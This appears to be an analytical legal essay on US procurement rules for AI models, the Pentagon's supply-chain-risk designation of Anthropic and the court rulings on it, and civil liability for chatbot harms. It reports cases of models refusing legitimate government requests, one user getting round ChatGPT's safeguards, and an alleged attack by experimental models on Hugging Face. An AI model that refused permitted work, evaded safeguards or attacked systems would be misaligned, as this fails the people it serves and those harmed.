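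## Government purchasing rules and limits on use

The American government is also a customer for AI and can object to the limits a developer places on use. A developer that forbids the use of its model in autonomous weapons has to get the Pentagon to accept that limit or lose the sale. In 2026 the Pentagon went further and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision.

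### The seller's terms and the government's

Purchasing law has traditionally favoured the seller's terms. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal contracts, requires agencies to buy commercial software under the licence the seller ordinarily offers the public, if that licence is consistent with federal law and meets the government's needs. A promise to cover the seller's losses without limit is inconsistent with federal law, because officials may not commit money that Congress has not provided. A ban on mass surveillance is lawful, so it can stay in the contract unless the agency decides that it needs that use. In that case, the agency can refuse the product or negotiate, but the rule does not let it accept the licence and ignore the ban.

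Two policies from early 2026 reversed this starting point. On 9 January the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In March the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs a catalogue that agencies use to buy commercial products, circulated a draft clause for its own AI contracts.

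GSA's draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. Under the draft, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the contractor's or developer's discretionary policies. The clause would have overridden the seller's commercial terms and made a company that resold another developer's model responsible for that developer's compliance.

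The ban on refusals had two exceptions that mattered for safety. It did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights, so refusals that came from training could apparently remain, but a developer would have had to remove a separate filter or a restriction in its usage policy. An agency and a contractor could also agree to change the licence terms for a particular order, so a developer could still have negotiated a limit, but would have had to ask for it with each order.

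The draft would also have made any surviving limits hard to enforce. It restricted human review of government data to what was strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident. Anthropic monitors most customers for misuse, but under this rule it would have had little room to read an agency's prompts to check whether officials were following its terms.

### From the March draft to the clause in force

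Sellers objected to much of this. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of government contractors, warned in April that unnecessary burdens could drive firms out of the market and leave the government less secure. The law firm Gibson Dunn described the clause as part of a broader effort to influence the design of AI systems through contract terms (*GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements*, 2026).

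GSA published a narrower draft on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the new licence covered only the purposes and scope of each contract and the features the seller offers commercially. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the change in its August comments, but said that developers of open-weight models could not meet some of the duties contractors would have to pass down to them. Mondaq's *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts The Problem To Implementation* (2026) lists a "no refusals" requirement among the obligations that remained in the June draft, but Crowell & Moring's summary does not mention one.

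GSA issued the clause on 28 September, effective 19 October. It used a class deviation, a departure from its own regulation that works as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment. The clause applies when a large language model is a material feature of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that the clause still overrides all the contractor's commercial agreements. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) describes a government licence to use the model but no ban on refusals. A developer is still safer writing any use limit into the order itself, because the clause may override a limit that appears only in the developer's standard terms.

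Reactions were more favorable than in the spring. FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* quotes civil-liberties groups and a procurement scholar who thought the text was much improved, although the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still saw provisions that could keep technology companies out. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

Parts of the clause support safety work. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the government may test a model for safety and suspend its use at any time, and a contractor must report within seven days any material change that weakens the model's safeguards. Other parts could unintentionally obstruct safety work. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* notes that contractors may not use government data to train or improve models unless the contract expressly authorises it. This rule protects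 official information, but if a government tester finds prompts that get round a model's safeguards, it could also stop the developer from using them to train a better filter. An agency that wants its testing to make the model safer should authorise this use before testing starts.

A developer that needs to replace a faulty model must also comply with notice periods. According to Legal 500, adding or replacing a model normally requires 30 days' written notice, with separate rules for emergencies. A serious safety fault would presumably qualify as an emergency, but the contract should define it as one.

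### The two limits Anthropic kept

The Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for some time. Defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024 and Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

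In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given the harm a mistake could do. A buyer can test this claim because it concerns how well the product works. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. This last argument is an opinion about what the government should be allowed to do, and officials had more reason to resent it from a supplier.

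On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

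Formal designations followed on 3 March under two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers to protect sensitive military systems from sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". Section 4713 of title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which Congress passed the year after the government ordered agencies to remove antivirus software made by the Russian company Kaspersky. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product, maliciously add functions to it, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt or control how it works. An agency head who uses this section must determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

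Congress wrote neither statute to settle a dispute over an American seller's contract terms, but the conflict resulted from deliberate decisions. Hegseth adopted the "any lawful use" policy in January and chose to use these powers after a negotiation over it failed.

### The California ruling

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in northern California, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims about the first statute and the wider bans. The government's only written rationale was a four-page memorandum, produced after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude inside national security systems. By August nobody disputed that the company had no such access, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

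The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for its criticism, which the First Amendment forbids. Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair process before punishing it, and that the company did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk.

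The government's own conduct was strong evidence against its claim that Anthropic was a danger. Days before making that claim, Hegseth proposed treating the company as essential to national security. Immediately after he made it, the Pentagon was still seeking a contract with Anthropic and wrote that "we are very close here". Officials later discussed using Mythos in several sensitive settings. MeriTalk reports that the ruling permanently blocked the designation but left the Pentagon free to choose a different vendor by lawful means.

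### The appeals court's reading of "manipulate"

A different court, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), reviewed the other designation because challenges under section 4713 go directly to it. On 25 September it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk that the statute covers.

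The decision depended heavily on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that Congress meant hostile acts, because the word appears alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously" in the definition. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority replied that the statute concerns what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever the motive. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude's design and operation by training restrictions into it.

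The majority cited occasions when restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. It also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract terms allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad, which had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas as writing that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage".

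One of the refusals looks like weaker evidence in light of the California record. In 2025 Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial model rather than Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The episode shows that safety training can get in the way of legitimate public work, but it offers little evidence about whether the company would disable a model it had built for the military.

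The two courts also described Anthropic's power over its product differently. Lin found that the two disputed limits were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. The appeals court was concerned that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". Both descriptions can be accurate, because Anthropic cannot access a model that the Pentagon already runs, but it trains the next version, which the Pentagon will want.

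On the constitutional claims, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. It also held that the Pentagon had notified the company promptly and given it a fair chance to respond. In its brief, Anthropic (2026) pointed out that it did not receive the 3 March determination until 19 March. However, the statute allows an agency to act first and give notice later in urgent cases.

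Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor in Anthropic's position must now agree "to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". In her view, Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

The appeals ruling did not reverse Lin's, because it concerned a different statute. The exclusion under section 4713 therefore remained in force. The Pentagon had ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and prohibited contractors from using them in Pentagon work. In June, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reported that the department had reviewed the designation and kept it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals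 court to rehear the case, which *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) listed as ongoing in mid-November.

### When the seller can change the product

The government's argument has force regardless of how it treated Anthropic. A missile does what its maker built it to do and the buyer can test a sample, whereas a language model can refuse an unfamiliar request for reasons that neither side foresaw, and its developer can change its behaviour with each new version. A commander who discovers a refusal during an operation has no time to renegotiate. Hegseth also told Anthropic that its competitors "would never hold any veto power over" the department. This complaint has a democratic principle behind it, because voters can remove a government that misuses a lawful power but have no such control over a supplier.

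Much of this applies to every developer, however. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quoted Katsas' concern at the May hearing that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao's description of it as "a fundamental black box". Neither problem is unique to Claude. Anthropic differed in having told the Pentagon in advance what it did not want the model to do. If that openness counts as evidence of a security risk, other sellers have a reason to keep their restrictions vague, and the military will know less about the products it buys.

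A second difficulty is the requirement to consider less intrusive measures. The Pentagon could have let the contract end, and Anthropic's chief executive repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The best reply is that ending the contract would not have removed Claude from products that other contractors supply to the military. An order confined to those products would address that concern, but Hegseth's original ban on all business with Anthropic went far beyond that.

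National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that a law associated with hostile or compromised suppliers may now apply to domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with what an agency wants to do. Nearly every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions for biological weapons, and the majority's definition of "manipulate" could cover that training too. These developers' main protection is the requirement that an official find the exclusion necessary, but courts usually defer to such findings on national security.

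A developer can use the contract to reduce the risk of a sudden failure, which was the more persuasive part of the Pentagon's case. Before the sale, it can list the requests a government model is known to refuse. It can also promise notice before changing those refusals, and agree how long it will keep the old version running while the agency looks for a replacement. These terms would not have satisfied an official who objected to the limits themselves.

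### Security approval and competition for contracts

Security reviews can delay an agency that wants to use a model early, even if it accepts the limits on the model's use. A cloud service that handles federal information generally needs approval under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), a common security review that saves each agency from repeating the whole assessment. The Pentagon adds its own "impact levels" for more sensitive data. Classified projects also require a facility security clearance, for which the government examines the company itself.

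Anthropic's clearance took 18 months. In June 2025 Claude also received approval for FedRAMP's "High" category and the Pentagon's impact levels 4 and 5, which cover sensitive but unclassified work. The court record doesn't say how long that review took. One company's clearance can't establish an average, but it shows how long the process can take. The company in the earlier example planned to release its model 12 weeks after approving the project. With an 18-month wait, it would have had to apply more than a year before that approval to have clearance by the release date.

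Developers often avoid part of the wait by selling through a cloud provider that already has approval. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reported in August 2025 that AI companies were doing this through Microsoft's and Amazon's platforms because their own FedRAMP reviews were often slow. This works well for finished models but less well for early testing, because a developer may not want to put an unreleased model on another company's platform, and adding a new model to an approved service can require a review.

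These delays have a good reason. An agency that tests a model's knowledge of nerve agents, or its ability to attack a military network, may reveal sensitive information in its questions. A faster process for safety testing would have to protect the questions as well as the answers.

Competition rules can add more time if the agency is buying. The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 generally requires agencies to let all qualified sellers compete. An agency may deal with a single company if only that company can meet its need or if the need is urgent, but it normally has to justify the choice in writing. A disappointed competitor can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional audit agency. A timely protest usually suspends the contract, and GAO has up to 100 days to decide, which is longer than the 12-week plan.

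An agency can buy more quickly from GSA's catalogue, and GSA added products from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to it in August 2025. But the catalogue lists commercial products, and a model in restricted release may not be one yet. If a developer helps an agency write the safety requirements for a later purchase, conflict-of-interest rules may also keep the developer from competing for that contract, because it could have written the requirements to suit its own model.

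### Free access and research agreements

Developers often want to let the government test a model for free. This avoids a purchase but raises a question under the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to accept "voluntary services" except in emergencies that threaten life or property. Congress wanted to stop people from doing unrequested work for an agency and then demanding payment, which would force Congress to find the money. A knowing and wilful violation is punishable by up to two years in prison.

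The government has long read the ban on voluntary services as not covering gratuitous ones, where the provider agrees in writing beforehand never to ask for payment. A developer can therefore usually offer free testing access under a short agreement. Offering computing credits or equipment requires more care, because an agency may need specific authority from Congress to accept gifts of property. The Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, has that authority, but an official may still hesitate to accept a valuable gift from a company whose product the agency is judging.

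In August 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. The memoranda set out a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after public release and to work with the companies on research into testing. Such a memorandum is quick to adapt and does not make testing compulsory. It generally records what the parties intend and does not by itself change the law on gifts or public records.

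A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) gives both sides firmer protection. Congress created CRADAs in the 1980s so that federal laboratories could work with companies. Both sides may contribute staff, services and equipment, but only the company may contribute money. A CRADA is not a purchase, so the rules on competition for contracts do not apply, and the statute expressly lets the laboratory accept what the company provides. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, used CRADAs for the consortium of companies and researchers it formed around CAISI, which was then called the AI Safety Institute.

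If the head of the agency wants the power to reject or change a CRADA that a government-run laboratory has negotiated, the statute requires the agreement to allow 30 days for that decision. The statute sets no other deadline, and drafting and negotiation take additional time. A developer can keep most of this delay out of its release schedule by signing a broad agreement once and adding a short work plan for each new model. The agreement should also state who may see the results, how long the tests will last and whether the government may keep a copy of the model.

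### Requests for test results

Once a federal agency holds a test result, anyone can request it under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency normally has 20 working days to respond and must release the record unless an exemption applies. The most useful exemption for developers is Exemption 4, which protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from someone else. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court made that exemption easier to use by no longer requiring proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm, at least when the company customarily keeps the information private and the government has promised to do the same.

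Suppose the invented company sends CAISI a description of how its model can attack hospital software. The company keeps the document secret and marks it confidential, so Exemption 4 probably protects it. If someone requests it, the agency should normally notify the company and consider its objections before releasing anything. The company can also sue to prevent disclosure.

CAISI's own report on the model is harder to protect from disclosure. The government wrote it, so Exemption 4 covers only the parts that would reveal what the company supplied. The exemption might not cover a finding that the model broke into a test network in four hours, even though that finding could help an attacker choose a model. Other exemptions may apply if the report is classified or is part of discussions about a policy not yet decided. A CRADA can protect much of what these exemptions don't, because the federal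 laboratory can agree to withhold commercially valuable results of the joint work for up to five years.

These protections weaken the case for the general exemption that OpenAI requested in 2025. A developer still faces some uncertainty and the cost of opposing a disclosure request, which may discourage a small company. But disclosure lets outsiders check whether the government found a danger and what it did next. A narrower exemption could cover only instructions that would help an attacker, and require publication of the main findings once the developer has fixed the fault. This would protect the sensitive part of a test and keep the government accountable for the rest.

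## Civil liability for dangers a developer finds or limits

Someone who sues a developer may be able to get a test report that a journalist cannot get under the Freedom of Information Act. In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. If a document is confidential, the court usually limits who may read it but still makes the company hand it over. A developer that looks for dangers can therefore create evidence against itself, but a court can also hold a company liable for not looking. The claim that civil liability punishes care is partly right about the evidence but leaves out this second kind of liability.

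### Negligence and defective products

A person who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby injured them. Whether care was reasonable depends on how likely and serious the harm was and what it would have cost to prevent. Under strict product liability, a company that sells a defective product must pay for the injuries it causes, even if the company was careful. A product can be defective because of its design or because it lacks an adequate warning.

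Plaintiffs often plead both strict liability and negligence. Raine and Raine do so in their *First Amended Complaint* against OpenAI, basing each claim on defective design and failure to warn. They sued in California, where a plaintiff who shows that a design caused an injury can require the company to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A company that had never tested its model would have little evidence of this.

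Courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about its design, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI told another Florida court in October 2026 that ChatGPT cannot be a product. If courts accept that argument, plaintiffs will depend more on negligence claims, in which the company's knowledge matters most.

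### A test report as proof of knowledge

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents' lawsuit against OpenAI relies heavily on the company's own monitoring. Hendrix (2025), in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, quotes the complaint as saying that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence. The parents argue that OpenAI could therefore have stopped the conversations. OpenAI also relies on its safety measures, replying that ChatGPT repeatedly encouraged him to seek help and that he got round its safeguards, as Shafaq News' *Chatbot suicide suit* reports.

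A company's knowledge of a danger makes it easier to prove that the harm was foreseeable. If the company consciously disregarded the danger, a jury may also award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a car whose fuel tank had failed in Ford's own crash tests. Ford had sold the car anyway, so the case discourages ignoring test results more than it discourages testing.

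Ignorance of a danger is a poor defence anyway, because a court deciding a negligence case considers what the company should have known. Courts generally expect a manufacturer to have an expert's knowledge of its product, including what reasonable testing would have revealed. If a developer skips a test that all its competitors run, the plaintiff can easily point to their practice as evidence of what reasonable testing includes.

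Following industry custom helps a defendant but does not guarantee success. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few other owners supplied them. OpenAI's response to a suit by California's attorney general resembles an argument from custom. The state accuses the company of knowingly testing experimental models without adequate safeguards before they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*, OpenAI said that it had investigated thoroughly and that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem. Even if so, a practice can be careless when the whole industry follows it. The suit also shows that developers must take care in how they test their models.

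### A safeguard as an undertaking

American law ordinarily imposes no general duty to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. A company may acquire one by offering protection. Section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, covers someone who undertakes a service for another that they should recognise as necessary to protect a third person. They can be liable for physical harm caused by their lack of reasonable care if at least one of three conditions holds:

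- their carelessness increased the risk;
- they had taken over a duty that the other party owed to the third person;
- the harm happened because the other party or the third person relied on them.

The lawsuits over the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, could test how far such a duty extends. In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who killed eight people the following February. OpenAI closed the account, but Van Rootselaar opened another. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the company's global affairs team, which Lehane leads, overruled them. OpenAI calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and denies that public relations played a part, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Infobae's *Una jueza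 de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI has said it calls the police when a risk is "imminent and credible", and that the conversations did not meet that threshold.

Section 324A gives the plaintiffs one way to argue that OpenAI owed them a duty, but its conditions are hard to meet. OpenAI could argue that closing the account left the town no less safe than if nobody had monitored the account, and that nobody in the town relied on its reviewers. The plaintiffs also make a simpler argument about the product itself, that ChatGPT engaged with the shooter's violent fantasies. A developer would face that claim even if it had never monitored its users.

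When an undertaking creates a duty, the company need only take reasonable care, and the duty covers only what it undertook to do. A developer should therefore describe its monitoring precisely, including who reviews an alert and when the developer will contact the police. A broad assurance of safety is riskier. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*).

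### A restricted release as an admission

A plaintiff can argue that a company would not have restricted a model it thought was safe. *Garcia* comes closest to this argument. Google employees had raised concerns in 2021 that users would read too much into a chatbot's words, and Google decided not to launch the model. Its developers later left and founded Character Technologies. The judge held that these allegations could support an inference that Google had "actual knowledge" of a defective product. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, objects that the judge could not yet consider what either company had done to fix the problem since 2021. The ruling let the case continue, and a fuller record might have defeated the inference.

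Plaintiffs have also cited a developer's restriction on one kind of output as evidence that it could have restricted another. The parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT coached her off her medication before she died. They note that OpenAI's published rules for its models firmly forbid reproducing copyrighted text but give less weight to the guidance against regulated medical advice. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build a similar safeguard for medical advice. The comparison shows at most that a firm rule was possible, because a model can refuse to copy a song more easily than it can separate dangerous medical advice from useful information.

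Public warnings can be used in the same way. British Columbia's attorney general cited AI executives' calls for a slowdown as a sign that they know their technology is risky, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. Anthropic is similarly exposed because it released Fable 5 only a week after saying that no developer it knew of had strong enough safeguards for general release. Someone injured by Fable would quote that statement. Anthropic would answer that its new safeguards were strong enough, and it would need records from that week to prove it.

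The best defence of a restricted release is that a product can be reasonably safe for some users and not for others. A prescription drug, for example, is not defective just because it would be dangerous if sold without a prescription. A judge can also exclude evidence of the restriction if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence. The restriction becomes damaging to the developer's case if the developer later drops it without a reason, so the developer should record what changed each time it admits more users.

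### A later fix as proof of an earlier defect

When a developer improves a model after an injury, the plaintiff can cite the improvement as evidence of what the company should have done earlier. OpenAI has told the press in several cases that the model involved is no longer available. After a Texas couple sued over their son's fatal overdose, the company also said it had continued to improve its safety systems, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuit as Texas Couple Alleges ChatGPT Role*.

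Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff cannot use a measure taken after an injury to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning, if the measure would have made that injury less likely. The rule exists partly so that companies will not delay repairs for fear of a lawsuit. The plaintiff may still use the repair to contradict a witness, or to show that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes that. The rule does not cover changes made before the injury, and many federal courts admit a company's analysis of what went wrong even when they exclude the resulting repair.

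Protection also depends on the court. California has its own rule, and in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the state's supreme court held that it does not apply to strict product liability. Many of the chatbot suits are in California's state courts. The Tumbler Ridge cases are in federal court, so Rule 407 should limit how the plaintiffs can use the changes OpenAI made to its police referrals after the shooting. In a California state court, a plaintiff with a strict liability claim could probably tell the jury about a similar change.

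Even there, leaving the fault in place would be a bad legal strategy. The next victim could show that the company knew of an injury and did nothing, which would support punitive damages much more strongly than a prompt repair would.

### The rulings so far

Courts have ruled more on access to documents and the order of proceedings than on fault. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). In April a federal judge let a separate suit continue. It concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. The judge was deciding whether the case could run alongside a state one, not whether ChatGPT was defective, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

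The most significant ruling on documents came on 3 December 2026, when Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep most of the Tumbler Ridge chat logs sealed. OpenAI had cited the Canadian police investigation, privacy law in British Columbia and a federal statute on stored communications. Corley found these grounds insufficient and noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy. But she allowed the redaction of "tactical advice and operational guidance" for making weapons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The redactions offer some reassurance to developers worried that a lawsuit would make dangerous test results public, but the ruling gives them little reason to expect a court to hide results that are merely embarrassing.

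### Legal privilege and the Meta documents

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications in which a company seeks or receives legal advice. It does not protect the underlying facts, so a developer cannot make test results secret by sending them to its lawyer. It also does not cover ordinary business discussion. In October 2025, a judge in a copyright case rejected most of OpenAI's confidentiality claims over internal messages because the messages did not qualify as legal advice, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025).

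The best documentary evidence that liability affects safety research comes from the social media industry. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams examined four documents from 2022 and 2023 in which Meta researchers discussed advice from the company's lawyers. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes advice to remove findings about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators could use them, and efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The lawyers gave this advice to limit Meta's liability while related suits were pending. Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had used the advice to obscure that liability, and held that the documents had lost their privilege under an exception for communications that further a crime, fraud or similar misconduct.

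Meta replied that nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings. In January 2026, two California courts considered the same documents and left the privilege in place. One found that the versions from before and after the advice both still existed, according to U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026). The other held that lawyers may confidentially advise a client on the direction of its research, provided nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. In July, the District of Columbia's appeals court declined to overturn Williams, but it held only that the ruling was not a clear and indisputable error, according to U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026).

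The disagreement is about whether plaintiffs may read the lawyers' advice; they can use the research under either view. The Chamber's brief, which defends the lawyers' role, also describes routine advice to employees not to write legal conclusions such as "this is negligence" in their notes. This may prevent careless accusations, but it can also make engineers afraid to describe faults plainly.

This is documented deterrence, but it occurred at a social media company and mainly affected what researchers studied and wrote down. The chatbot cases include no equivalent example of an AI developer abandoning a safety test for fear of a civil suit. Some developers may plausibly have done so, but this remains conjecture. The largest developers are also less free to stay ignorant than the theory assumes. *Simple summary of AI Safety laws* (Miller, Matilda and PauseAI UK, 2026), a briefing for British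 politicians, explains that the EU, California and New York all require them to have safety and testing frameworks and to report serious incidents, and that these records may become evidence in civil cases.

### When a test pays for the company

A calculation with invented numbers shows when the fear of liability would lead a company to skip a test. Suppose that a model has a 2 per cent chance of causing $500 million of harm. A $2 million test, with the repairs that follow, would lower the chance to 1 per cent. But if harm occurred anyway, plaintiffs could use the report, so the chance of a court holding the company liable would rise from 40 to 60 per cent. The company's expected liability is the probability of harm, times the probability of being held liable, times the size of the harm:

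- without the test: 0.02 × 0.40 × $500 million = $4 million;
- with the test: 0.01 × 0.60 × $500 million = $3 million.

The test costs $2 million but reduces expected liability by only $1 million, so a company that considered only liability would skip it. Yet the test is well worth its cost to society because it reduces expected harm from $10 million to $5 million. The same conflict arises for any test with these effects that costs between $1 million and $5 million.

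The incriminating report explains only part of the gap. If the report made no difference in court and the chance of liability stayed at 40 per cent, the test would save the company $2 million. That is still $3 million less than it saves society, because the company expects not to pay for 60 per cent of the harm it causes. In this example, the rule that punishes testing is therefore a smaller problem than the weakness of liability in general.

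The table changes the legal rule and keeps the other figures.

| Legal rule | Chance of liability, untested and tested | Expected liability, untested and tested | Does the $2 million test pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report helps plaintiffs | 40% and 60% | $4 million and $3 million | No |
| Report makes no difference | 40% and 40% | $4 million and $2 million | Breaks even |
| Courts are stricter with untested models | 70% and 60% | $7 million and $3 million | Yes |
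| Full immunity | 0% and 0% | Nothing in either case | No |
| Immunity for tested models only | 40% and 0% | $4 million and nothing | Yes |

A company that tested but made no repairs would face expected liability of $6 million, more than if it had never tested. With these odds in court, testing reduces expected liability only if the resulting repairs lower the probability of harm by more than a third. A lawyer who advises against testing may therefore be assuming that the company will not act on the results.

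Nobody knows the real percentages. A thorough test followed by a repair might make a court less likely to find negligence, in which case the first row is too pessimistic. The example also leaves out the sales a company loses when its product hurts people. It omits punitive damages too, which would strengthen the case against testing without repair.

### The revised European directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers strictly liable to individuals for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some damage to property and data. It does not cover purely financial losses or property used only for professional purposes, so a bank that loses money in an AI-assisted attack would need another basis for its claim.

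The directive makes it harder for a company to benefit from not testing. If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. A company can usually defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This standard is objective, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance.

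Under the directive, a product is not defective solely because the company later released a better version or an update, but a court may take a safety recall into account. Developers remain responsible for defects caused by updates, or by a lack of necessary security updates, while the software is under their control. This gives them a legal reason to keep repairing a model after release.

Miller and colleagues may be too pessimistic in thinking that the burden of proving causation will still prevent most claimants from getting compensation. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the directive lets a court presume a defect, causation or both. But the claimant must still show that whatever the court is asked to presume is likely, and national courts have yet to apply these rules to a chatbot.

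### The dispute over liability shields

In the 2025 letter to the White House, Lehane gave relief from state AI safety laws as one example of the "liability protections" that CAISI's partners should get. He argued that state liability regimes create uncertainty, and that protection would encourage companies of all sizes to join in testing and developing standards. The letter does not say whether an injured person could still sue for ordinary negligence. Barring such suits would go much further than overriding a state reporting rule, which would leave most victims' claims intact.

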